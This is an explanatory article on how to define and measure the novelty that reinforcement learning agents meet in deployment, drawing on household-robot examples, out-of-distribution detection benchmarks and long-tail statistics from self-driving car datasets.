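# How often reinforcement learning agents meet new task instances in the real world, and whether novelty requires search

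## What counts as a new task instance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It repeats this cycle until the episode ends, for example when a game is over, a car has arrived or a robot has run out of time. The sum of an episode's rewards is its return. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Developers then deploy the policy in a car, a house or a web browser, where in many cases it learns nothing further.

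Training cannot cover every situation an agent will meet in deployment. How many new situations the agent meets, and how different they are, affects how people should build such agents and what kind of agent training produces. Evan Hubinger and co-authors argued in 2019 that if most of the situations an agent meets are new, training will favour agents that search for a solution at run time over agents that apply learned rules. Testing a claim like this requires a definition of "new", and researchers use the word for several quite different things.

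### Tasks, instances and contexts

A household robot's task might be to clear dirty dishes from a table into the sink. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a distribution over starting states. If the robot has camera images instead of the full state, the description also needs a set of possible observations and a function from states to observations.

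A single Markov decision process (MDP) describes one kitchen, so clearing dishes in general requires a family of MDPs. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) represents such a family as a contextual MDP. This adds a context $c$, which is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and stays fixed throughout. The context can change everything except the set of actions. In the kitchen, it determines where the plates are (the starting state), how slippery they are (the transition function), how the light falls on the worktop (the observation function) and whether the owner wants the wine glasses left alone (the reward). A task instance is the ordinary MDP that results from fixing the context, such as this kitchen with tonight's dishes and tonight's request. For a policy that recommends medical treatment, each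 new patient is a new context. For a self-driving car, the context includes the city, weather, time of day and destination.

Training draws on one set of contexts, $C_{train}$, and testing on another, $C_{test}$. The quantity of interest is the policy's average return over the test contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid c \in C_{test})}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, M_c)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $M_c$ is the MDP for context $c$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected return in that MDP. Researchers call generalisation zero-shot when the policy gets no training or practice in the test contexts beforehand. Kirk and colleagues let the policy remember what has happened so far in the episode, so it can respond to what it finds even though it no longer learns. For example, a robot whose first pull fails to open a drawer can pull harder, if it learned to do so in training.

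In the broadest sense, an instance is new if its context is not in $C_{train}$. This definition is too broad to be very useful, because a kitchen with one extra plate counts as just as new as a kitchen on a ship in a storm.

### Four grades of novelty

The mildest form of novelty is an unseen draw from the training distribution. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, a program generates each level from a numeric seed. The standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full distribution of levels. Almost every test level is new to the policy, but all come from the same generator as the training levels. The household equivalent is a robot that has worked in 200 flats in a block and then enters another with the same fittings but different crockery.

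The next grade is a new combination of familiar parts. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses two familiar values that never occurred together. Similarly, a robot that has handled wet plates on steel and dry plates on wood faces a new combination when it first handles a wet plate on wood. Strictly, such a pair is also out of distribution, because it has probability zero under the training distribution. It gets a separate grade because a policy that had learned the effect of each factor separately would have enough information to handle the new pair. But this kind of training does little to help a policy learn those separate effects, because the two factors never vary together.

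In a fully out-of-distribution instance, the parts themselves are unfamiliar or very rare in training, such as friction of 0.2 or a sink with a motion sensor when every training sink had a handle. A policy transferred from simulation to a real kitchen usually faces such instances too. An instance can be absent from the training sample without being out-of-distribution. For example, an arrangement of plates that the robot never encountered may be ordinary under $p(c)$.

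These grades differ in expected difficulty. Kirk and colleagues, following an earlier ranking by Ke and co-workers, rank values between familiar ones on an ordered scale as easiest, followed by unseen combinations involving unordered categories, values beyond the end of a familiar scale, and wholly new categories. In 2021, they saw no reason to expect an ordinary reinforcement learning policy to act correctly at entirely unseen values without prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about the variation, or adaptation on the spot. Published tests also cover some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and 29 the observations, while only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Much of what the field knows about new instances therefore concerns rearranged objects and changed appearances, which take less engineering to produce than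 a simulator with adjustable physics.

The fourth grade is a change in the rules of the environment. For example, a plumber might replace a kitchen tap with one that turns the other way. The room looks the same, but the agent's usual movement no longer opens the tap.

### When the rules change

Researchers study this last grade as open-world learning, and they disagree about what qualifies. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an agent that performs acceptably in some range of environments and then has limited experience of one in which "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance". The agent has to work out when the change happened and how to revise what it knows. His example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, currents drag it off course and chemical reactions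 near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. Langley sorts such changes by whether they alter space and the fields in it (such as salinity), the kinds of object, the processes that move things, or the constraints on what can happen, which include physical laws and social norms.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, drop the requirement of harm. They compare the present state of the world $\check{w}$ with every state $w$ in the agent's past experience $E_t$, using a measure of dissimilarity $D$ that depends on the task. The state is new if even its nearest match is too far away:

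$$\min_{w \in E_t} D(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

The threshold $\delta$ depends on how exact a match the task needs. The framework measures harm separately as regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. It also distinguishes novelty in the world from novelty in the observations, because the agent perceives the world only through its sensors. The reversed tap is new in the world, but the camera cannot detect the reversal until the robot turns the handle.

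In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) defines a novelty as a sudden, previously unseen change that turns one MDP into another. He sorts novelties by how they affect the length of the best solution. A barrier makes it longer (a door that took one key now takes two), a shortcut makes it shorter (the door no longer needs a key), and a delta leaves the length unchanged (the door needs a different key).

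The definitions disagree about changes that open a shortcut. Suppose someone removes the child lock from the cupboard under the sink, and the robot, which never used that cupboard, works as before. Its performance has not degraded, so Langley's problem does not arise. Balloch counts the change as a novelty. Boult and colleagues do too if it passes their threshold, and they use regret to measure what the robot loses by ignoring the cupboard. Such a loss occurred in one of Balloch's grid-world experiments. Lava that used to end the episode became safe to cross, but an agent built on Dreamer, a method that trains a policy inside a learned model of the world, never found the quicker route. The terms differ too. Balloch uses "nuisance novelty" for a change that leaves the best solution the same, whereas Boult and colleagues use it for a change that causes quite different losses from the world's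 side and from the agent's. They call a harmless change "managed".

This work also differs from the rest in when changes can occur. A contextual MDP can treat a rule change between two episodes as a new context, but it can't represent a change in the middle of an episode, because the context has to stay constant until the episode ends. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) defines an open world by unexpected change while the agent is operating.

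Novelty and difficulty can have little to do with each other, as Boult and colleagues showed in an experiment with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent simulated both pushes one step ahead and chose the one with the better predicted result. The experimenters changed the real conditions without updating the agent's simulation. Over a reasonable range, changes to gravity, pole length or pushing force did not hurt the agent's performance. Adding a constant sideways force on the cart did, and stronger forces hurt it more. The sideways force changes which push is right, whereas different gravity changes how fast the pole falls but presumably seldom changes which way the agent should push.

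### The problem of grain

All of these definitions leave open how finely to describe the instance. At the level of camera pixels, no two moments in any kitchen are identical, so every instance is new. At the level of "put a cup in a sink", hardly any are. The framework of Boult and colleagues makes this choice explicit but leaves it to the user. If $D$ is raw pixel distance and $\delta$ is zero, the robot faces novelty many times a second. If $D$ is instead a measure that gives zero for any two states needing the same movements, the robot may go a month without any. A report that 90% of an agent's instances are new therefore means very little unless it also states how finely the instances were described.

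One possible test of whether a sample is new is geometric: whether it lies outside the region covered by the training samples. The usual way to define that region is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle between them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it as extrapolation.

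The convex hull test fails in high dimensions, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows. The paper starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose $N$ points are drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball, and then one more is drawn the same way. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point lies inside the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold, taken at face value, is about 11 trillion points, and a 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the reason in an appendix: nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its boundary. A new sample from the same distribution therefore almost always falls outside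 the hull of the earlier ones.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether it would matter if real images filled only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixels. They used points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. Replacing pixels with the features that a trained network computes did not help much either. The researchers chose features at random from the 512 computed by ResNet18, an image classifier, for photographs in the large ImageNet collection. With 10 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

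Networks of this kind still classify such images well, so knowing that an image lies outside the hull hardly helps predict whether a network will fail. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes half of the argument. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions along which it mainly varies, and most test samples lay inside the hull in that smaller space. But he too found that hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion. The same sort of test image thus counts as extrapolation in one space and interpolation in another, which is the problem of grain again. Both papers study classifiers, which take no actions. The geometry also applies to a robot's camera images, but the good performance may not carry over. Hull membership is informative in a space with a few well-chosen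 axes, such as the friction and gravity of the earlier example, but choosing those axes requires someone to decide beforehand what matters.

A better test of whether an instance is new is whether it needs behaviour that the policy lacks. Replacing a blue cup with a red one changes thousands of pixel values, but the robot can use the same movements. The old movement no longer works on the reversed tap, even though almost no pixels change. In Boult and colleagues' terms, this is a question about regret. The answer depends on the policy, so the same kitchen can be new for one robot and routine for another with a wider repertoire.

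The question has two drawbacks. First, calculating exact regret requires knowing the best action, which nobody does outside simple simulations, and even an estimate usually comes only after the agent has acted. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as distances between data sets or falls in success rate. Second, it can be hard to say which behaviour was missing. A robot that leaves a cup on the table in a dim kitchen may have no suitable grasp, or it may have the grasp and fail to recognise the cup. Searching through possible grasps would help only in the first case, so the difference matters for the claim about search.

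### Is some novelty unavoidable?

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, from 2024, implies that no amount of training could remove novelty altogether. It holds that the world is far too large and detailed for an agent to represent completely, so whatever the agent has learned leaves something out. If so, an agent does better to keep adapting, using its limited capacity for whatever it currently faces, than to settle on one fixed solution.

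The first assumption is that the agent is small relative to its world. Formal versions of the big world hypothesis have tended to impose this with an explicit limit on the agent. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* objects that such limits can be ad hoc and may reduce the benefit of building a larger agent. It instead derives the constraint from the agent's place inside its environment, so the constraint holds whatever the agent's capacity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) had made a related point. To model the world in every detail, an agent that is part of it would also have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

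This seems right about exact models, but clearing a table does not require one. To conclude that an agent with an incomplete model will often meet novelty that matters, we must also assume that the omitted details keep turning up in its work and change what it should do. That is much more true of some jobs than others. A robot that only moves identical cups along one counter is also far smaller than its world, but it may never need a movement it has not already learned.

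## How can novelty be measured?

People can roughly measure how often an agent meets details that were missing from its training. They can count the rare kinds of instance, calculate how far an instance is from the training data, or check how much worse the agent performs on it. These methods can give opposite results about whether the same instance, such as a particular kitchen, is new.

### Counting kinds of instance

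Suppose a household robot has logged 10,000 episodes, and an analyst has sorted them into types, such as "wet glass on a steel worktop". Some types occur hundreds of times, and 120 others occur exactly once. The analyst wants to know the chance that the next episode belongs to a type that is not in the log. Raw frequencies don't help, because every unseen type has a frequency of zero.

The standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which grew out of his work with Alan Turing on breaking the Enigma cipher. It divides the number of types seen once, $\phi_1$, by the number of observations, $n$:

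$$\hat{M} = \frac{\phi_1}{n} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

The formula estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the types absent from the sample. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain it as a leave-one-out calculation. The calculation removes each episode from the log in turn and checks whether its type occurs among the other 9,999. If it does not, that episode would have been new to a robot that had seen only the rest. This is true of 120 episodes, or 1.2%.

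*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate between $0.608/n$ and $0.618/n$. With 10,000 episodes, that means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 1.2%. But the worst case assumes an unusually difficult distribution, and the error should be much smaller here because so few types were seen exactly once.

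Estimating the missing mass to within a small fraction of its true value, such as a tenth, is harder. The Good-Turing estimate can do this when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare types together hold a lot of probability. It fails for some distributions in which rare types quickly become negligible. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no estimator can achieve this kind of accuracy for every distribution. Driving and housework probably have heavy tails, so this limit may matter less there.

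The bigger weakness is that the estimate depends on how the analyst chooses the types. Suppose her types combine the object, the surface and the lighting. If she drops the lighting, 105 of the 120 episodes that were alone in their type might now share a type with others, leaving 15 and an estimate of 0.15%. If she keeps the lighting and adds the exact position of every plate, all 10,000 episodes become unique and the estimate rises to 100%. Coarser types can never raise the estimate, because an episode that is alone in a broad type was also alone in the narrower one.

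Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, show how much this choice matters with real traffic. They used a neural network to sort three-second drone recordings of German motorways into categories. They then simulated how many recordings a data set would need for 95% confidence that it included every known category, plus a hypothetical unseen one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It would need 3,853 recordings with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253, because finer sorting creates rarer categories, which take longer to collect. By this standard, the team's own training set of 9,841 recordings would be complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128.

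When the hypothetical category had a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the number of categories hardly mattered, and all three versions needed about 300,000 recordings. These figures are approximate because the team ran far fewer simulations than its own formula required. The team also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, so the category frequencies don't match those of real traffic. The team found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

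The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution, which is often untrue of robot logs. Suppose a robot works ten episodes in each kitchen before moving on, and each kitchen counts as a type. After 10,000 episodes, it has worked in 1,000 kitchens. No kitchen appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though a kitchen chosen at random from a large country would almost certainly be new to the robot.

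Pananjady and colleagues analyze a similar case, a "sticky" sequence that usually repeats its last item and occasionally jumps to a random one from a very large set. Items missing from the sample can hold more than three-quarters of the probability while the estimate stays close to zero. Their correction compares each observation only with those outside a surrounding window long enough for the dependence to fade. The error then depends on the number of observations divided by the time the dependence takes to fade. Very roughly, if that takes 100 episodes, a log of 10,000 episodes is equivalent to about 100 independent ones. For the robot, a simpler correction is to count kitchens instead of episodes. Each of the 1,000 kitchens then occurs once, so the estimate is 100%. Such corrections don't help if the company starts selling the robot in another country, because the next kitchen then comes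 from a different distribution.

Sometimes the question is about one particular event, such as a pipe bursting while the robot is at the sink. If the event has probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the "rule of three":

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an analyst sees no burst pipe in 10,000 episodes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.03% per episode. The rule also explains a figure that Roßberg and colleagues quote from an earlier simulation by Hauer and co-workers. With 15 categories, a data set needed 2,991 samples to include an unseen category of probability 0.001, and the rule gives 3,000.

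*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes the probability of one unseen event from the total probability of all unseen events. In the robot's case, each unseen type can have a probability of at most 0.03% while all of them together total 1.2%, provided there are at least 40 such types. A developer who checks feared events one by one may therefore find each negligible and still deploy a robot that meets something new every week.

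### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance measures do not require anyone to sort instances into types. A common one passes an instance $x$ through a trained network, takes the list of features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes, and finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Distance in feature space gives a degree of novelty, while the convex hull test gives only a yes or no. A researcher can set a threshold using fresh instances from the training distribution, such as the distance that only 1% of them exceed. This measure can miss important differences because a network learns features that help with its original task. If every tap in training turned the same way, the features may not encode the direction. Two kitchens whose taps turn in different directions can then have nearly identical features, even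 though they require different movements.

A classifier two-sample test compares whole sets of instances. The researcher mixes images from training and deployment, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy $\hat{a}$ on $m$ images that it has not seen, half from each source. If the two sets have the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%. The test statistic is

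$$z = \frac{\hat{a} - 0.5}{\sqrt{1/(4m)}}$$

With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 54% gives $z \approx 2.5$, which would rarely happen by chance. But the classifier can use any difference between the images. If the robots in customers' homes have a slightly newer camera, the classifier may reach 99% even if no kitchen requires a new movement. The test also cannot identify which deployment images are new.

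Two other measures use learned models of the environment's dynamics, which predict the next state from the current state and action. The first trains $M$ such models on different resamples of the training data and measures how much their predictions $\hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1}$ differ from their average $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

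This is ensemble disagreement. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ where they had little. The other measure is prediction error, the distance between what a model predicted and what happened:

$$e_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Disagreement between models and prediction error do not always match. Disagreement depends only on the situation and the action, so a robot can calculate it before it moves. At a reversed tap, however, all the models make the same wrong prediction about the flow of water, so disagreement is low. Prediction error is large there, but the robot can calculate it only after turning the handle. Prediction error can also be large when nothing is new, because some outcomes, such as where a dropped fork lands, are hard to predict in any kitchen.

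Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of change that a detector might look for. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics, as when the owner repaints the kitchen. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, as when the plumber reverses the tap. They also argue that earlier tests were too easy because the added noise was independent from one moment to the next. Real faults often persist. A smudge on a lens, for example, causes a run of similar errors, and each reading may look plausible given the one before.

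When Nasvytis and colleagues added noise that was correlated over time, the leading detectors, which relied on prediction error at single steps, missed it. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics over a stretch of observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings, and flags unusual combinations. It did better than the existing detectors.

### How well do detectors work?

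*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent observes eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four actions. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights by a trained policy. They then recorded 20 flights of up to 500 steps for each of nine kinds of change, introducing the change a third of the way through each flight.

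They scored each detector mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a moment after the change gets a higher novelty score than a moment from a normal flight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result for each kind of change was as follows.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series statistics | 0.999 |
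| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series statistics | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of states in normal flights | 0.997 |
| Every movement exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.927 |
| Engine command stuck | Density of states in normal flights | 0.919 |
| Movements exaggerated more and more | Prediction error | 0.869 |
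| Readings arriving late | Prediction error | 0.697 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 |

Detectors found most corrupted readings almost perfectly but did much worse when the change showed only after a particular action, as with the reversed tap. Averaged over all nine changes, prediction error had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, while ensemble disagreement reached 0.720. Which changes were hardest to detect depended partly on how strong the researchers made them. When they exaggerated movements by different amounts, the AUROC for prediction error rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest.

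A detector with a high AUROC can still raise alarms late. The prediction-error detector took 272 steps on average to raise one, out of the 334 steps remaining after the change. Its alarm threshold was the largest error it had produced on normal validation data, so it gave few false alarms but reacted late. When only the main engine's effect changed, its average delay was the full 334 steps, so it effectively never raised an alarm. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the changed moments would also have flagged 88% of the normal ones.

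The researchers also found that the choice of comparison can make a detector look better than it is. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared moments before and after the change within the same flight. But its scores also rose towards the end of normal flights. When they compared each changed moment with the same moment of a normal flight, the AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance. Tests on a household robot could easily mislead in the same way, because a nearly clear table looks different from a full one even in a normal run.

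All of these results come from one game with one policy and no camera images. It seems safe to conclude that no single detector suits every kind of change, but it is much less clear how well any of them would work in a kitchen.

### Measuring consequences

Another approach ignores how an instance looks and measures what happens to the agent's performance. The most common measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on training instances minus the average return on unseen ones:

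$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{train}(\pi) - J_{test}(\pi)$$

If a robot clears 90% of the dishes in its training kitchens and 60% in new ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues point out that a small gap may not indicate good performance. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. The gap is also hard to interpret if rewards in the test instances are not comparable with those in training. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by their test performance and using the gap as a supplement, for example when a developer cares more about avoiding surprises than about the highest average.

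The gap also mixes novelty with difficulty. Perhaps the new kitchens have more dishes on high shelves, where no robot of this size could reach them. Regret against a specialist separates the two. For a context $c$, it compares the policy $\pi$ with an agent $\pi_c$ trained on that very instance:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \mathcal{R}(\pi_c, M_c) - \mathcal{R}(\pi, M_c)$$

If a robot trained in the new kitchens clears only 65% of the dishes there, the original robot's regret is 5 points, and most of the 30-point gap reflects harder kitchens. Measuring regret this way requires training another agent on every instance tested, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely in a stranger's home. This second agent may also be far from the best possible, in which case the measured regret is too low.

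Even this comparison can be unfair if the policy lacks information that the specialist has. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes, as a condition for fair tests, that a single policy should exist that is optimal on every training and test instance. This condition holds almost automatically in supervised learning, because a photograph of a dog has the same correct label whatever else is in the data set, but it isn't automatic in reinforcement learning.

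Changing the textures in a video game meets the condition because the best action stays the same, but changing gravity in a robot simulation may not. In many tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, and it can't tell how strong gravity is from a single observation. The best action depends on the strength of gravity, so no policy that reacts only to the current observation can be optimal under both strong and weak gravity. Training can still find the policy with the best average score, but that policy may not be the best at any one gravity setting. A low score would then reflect missing information rather than poor generalisation.

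Researchers can repair such a test by adding the hidden variable to the observation, or by giving the policy a memory from which it can infer the variable. Memory makes the test fairer but doesn't always remove the unfairness completely. For example, if two identical-looking taps turn opposite ways, a robot with a memory can try one direction and then the other, but a wrong first attempt still takes a moment that a specialist for that tap wouldn't lose.

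The generalisation gap and regret, as defined here, describe performance on an instance without further training. When the rules change and the agent can keep learning, the speed of recovery matters too. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, built a set of grid worlds whose rules change partway through training and proposed four measures:

- Resilience is the agent's performance just after the change, before it adapts, minus that of an agent acting at random.
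- One-shot adaptive performance is its performance after a single episode in the changed world.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level it finally settles at, again compared with a random agent.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps it needs to settle, so a lower number is better.

In their demonstration, an agent had to open a door in a six-by-six grid containing two keys. One key worked while the agent trained for 500,000 steps using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Then only the other key worked. Resilience was 0.053, on a task where a random agent always scored zero. After one episode the agent scored 0.22. Its reward settled at about 0.8, below its earlier level, after about 300,000 more steps. The agent had no special means of adapting and just continued to train, so the researchers treat its results as a lower bound for future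 methods.

These measures also have gaps. Comparing an agent's final performance with a random agent's does not show how much better the agent could have done, so an agent that misses a new shortcut can still score well. In his later thesis, Balloch calculates adaptive efficiency only from runs in which performance settled on both the old and new tasks, so a method that often fails to recover can look fast because the average leaves out its failures. He also reports a measure that adds the final reward on the old task to the area under the reward curve on the new one, and this measure includes runs that never recover.

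### When the measures disagree

In a kitchen that the robot knows well, the owner might paint the white walls and cupboards dark green, or a plumber might fit the reversed tap.

The green kitchen looks very new by most distance measures. Its images may lie far from the training images in feature space, and a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly. Whether it is new by a count depends on whether the analyst included wall colour in her types. Yet the plates are in the same places and the same movements clear them, so a policy that ignores wall colour has no regret.

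The reversed tap gives the opposite pattern. The analyst would classify the kitchen as a type she already has, the image distance is close to zero, and ensemble disagreement is low. Only prediction error reveals the change, and only after the robot has turned the handle. Regret is high from the first attempt, because the robot's familiar movement for opening a tap shuts this one.

Of these measures, regret therefore comes closest to measuring whether an instance demands new behaviour. But high regret may mean only that the robot fails to recognise the plates against the green cupboards. Researchers can check this in a simulator by giving the robot the plates' true positions. If its performance recovers, the problem was recognition; otherwise, the robot probably lacks a suitable movement or a way of choosing one.

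## How often do self-driving cars meet situations outside their training?

Operators of self-driving cars have logged millions of miles, so we have better data on unusual instances in driving than in housework. Most of those miles are uneventful, but the rest contain what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together not negligible, such as a flock of birds on the road or a cyclist losing control beside the car.

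### From 6.4 million miles to about 2,000

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built a public data set of 4,021 long-tail driving segments. To check their selection method, they ran it on a recent set of driving logs and recorded how much remained after each step:

- The logs covered 6,391,012 miles.
- Hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, selected 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%.
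- Human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, which leaves about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

That is roughly one mile in 3,100. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year would meet about four such miles annually.

A self-driving fleet meets situations outside its training every day. Sherwood News' *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. That is about 99 million more miles in 181 days, or 547,000 a day. If the fleet's driving resembles the logs, it covers about 175 long-tail miles a day. The number may be higher, because Waymo's 270 million miles come from a safety analysis of only five metropolitan areas.

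These are shares of miles, and the number of events could be quite different. Each segment in the public data set lasts 20 seconds, in which a car going 30 miles per hour covers only a sixth of a mile. If the 2,070 miles are the combined length of such segments, they would contain about 12,400 events, or one every 515 miles and over 1,000 a day for the fleet.

### Why rare does not mean unseen

The selection method sorts driving into eleven categories. Nine cover construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, vehicles cutting in, debris and special vehicles such as fire engines. The other two are "spotlight", for specially chosen scenes, and "others", for whatever remains. The rules cover some alarming events, such as fire at the roadside, but also things that most drivers do regularly, such as merging on a freeway or overtaking on a narrow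 road.

Someone at Waymo had to think of each of these situations before writing a rule for it, and a policy trained on the company's logs could have learned from thousands of examples. The 0.03% figure therefore measures how rare these situations are. Most of them are probably familiar kinds of event with new details.

The method is also weakest at finding events that nobody anticipated. The rules depend on labels Waymo's software adds automatically, such as detected objects and their tracks, so an object the software missed might not trigger any rule. For the spotlight category, the team used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects, but someone still had to choose which objects to look for.

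The reviewers could not correct such omissions either, because they saw only the 0.1% that the automatic step had selected. If one in every thousand discarded miles contained something they would have kept, the long-tail total would be about 8,450 miles, four times the reported figure. Reviewing a random sample of the discarded miles would show whether this is a serious problem.

Xu and colleagues do not report how many types of event occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of unseen types cannot be calculated. For any single type that never occurred in 6.4 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one occurrence every 2.1 million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the private car would meet it once in almost 180 years on average, and Waymo's fleet would meet it about every four days.

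Even a strange event may not require a new movement. In most of the public segments the car keeps moving straight ahead, a category that includes hard braking and swerving. Turns account for about 30%, lane changes for 10.3% and on-ramp manoeuvres for 1.7%. A car that can brake, swerve and change lanes can already make most of the movements it needs, but it may not be able to recognise within a second or two which one the situation requires.

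### Other definitions of the long tail

Other data sets published in 2026 define the long tail so differently that the same drive can be inside one and outside another.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, use a statistical threshold for part of their KITScenes LongTail data set, which contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios from south-west Germany. They rank the kinds of driving in an older data set, nuScenes, by frequency and define the long tail as whatever remains after the most common kinds have covered 80% of the data. About 88% of nuScenes scenarios take place in daylight, so all night driving counts as long tail. Yet night driving makes up about 12% of nuScenes, which makes it almost 400 times as common as the driving that Waymo's reviewers kept.

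The threshold also depends on the reference data. The top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h, so overtaking at more than 100 km/h counts as long tail, though it is routine on a German motorway. The team also added road closures, accidents, bad weather and construction zones, and some ordinary driving at intersections to test whether models follow instructions.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects events by whether they change what the car does. It started with logs that engineers at Motional, another self-driving car developer, had already filtered. A version of Gemini scored each 30-second clip for difficulty from 1 to 10, and clips scoring 5 or more went to human experts. An unusual object qualified only if it made the car brake, yield, stop, change lanes or otherwise alter its behaviour. The experts confirmed 81.72% of the clips they received.

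This is closer to testing whether an instance requires new behaviour, but it is still a weaker condition. A car that brakes for a pedestrian changes its behaviour, but it has probably braked for pedestrians many times before.

Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) focus on road works in *Dash2Sim*. They turned dashcam videos from 17 US cities into 4,244 simulated scenes and tested several planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on a verified subset of 2,201. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving. Three of them scored between 18 and 33 on a 100-point scale, while a rule-based planner scored 53 and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 57.5.

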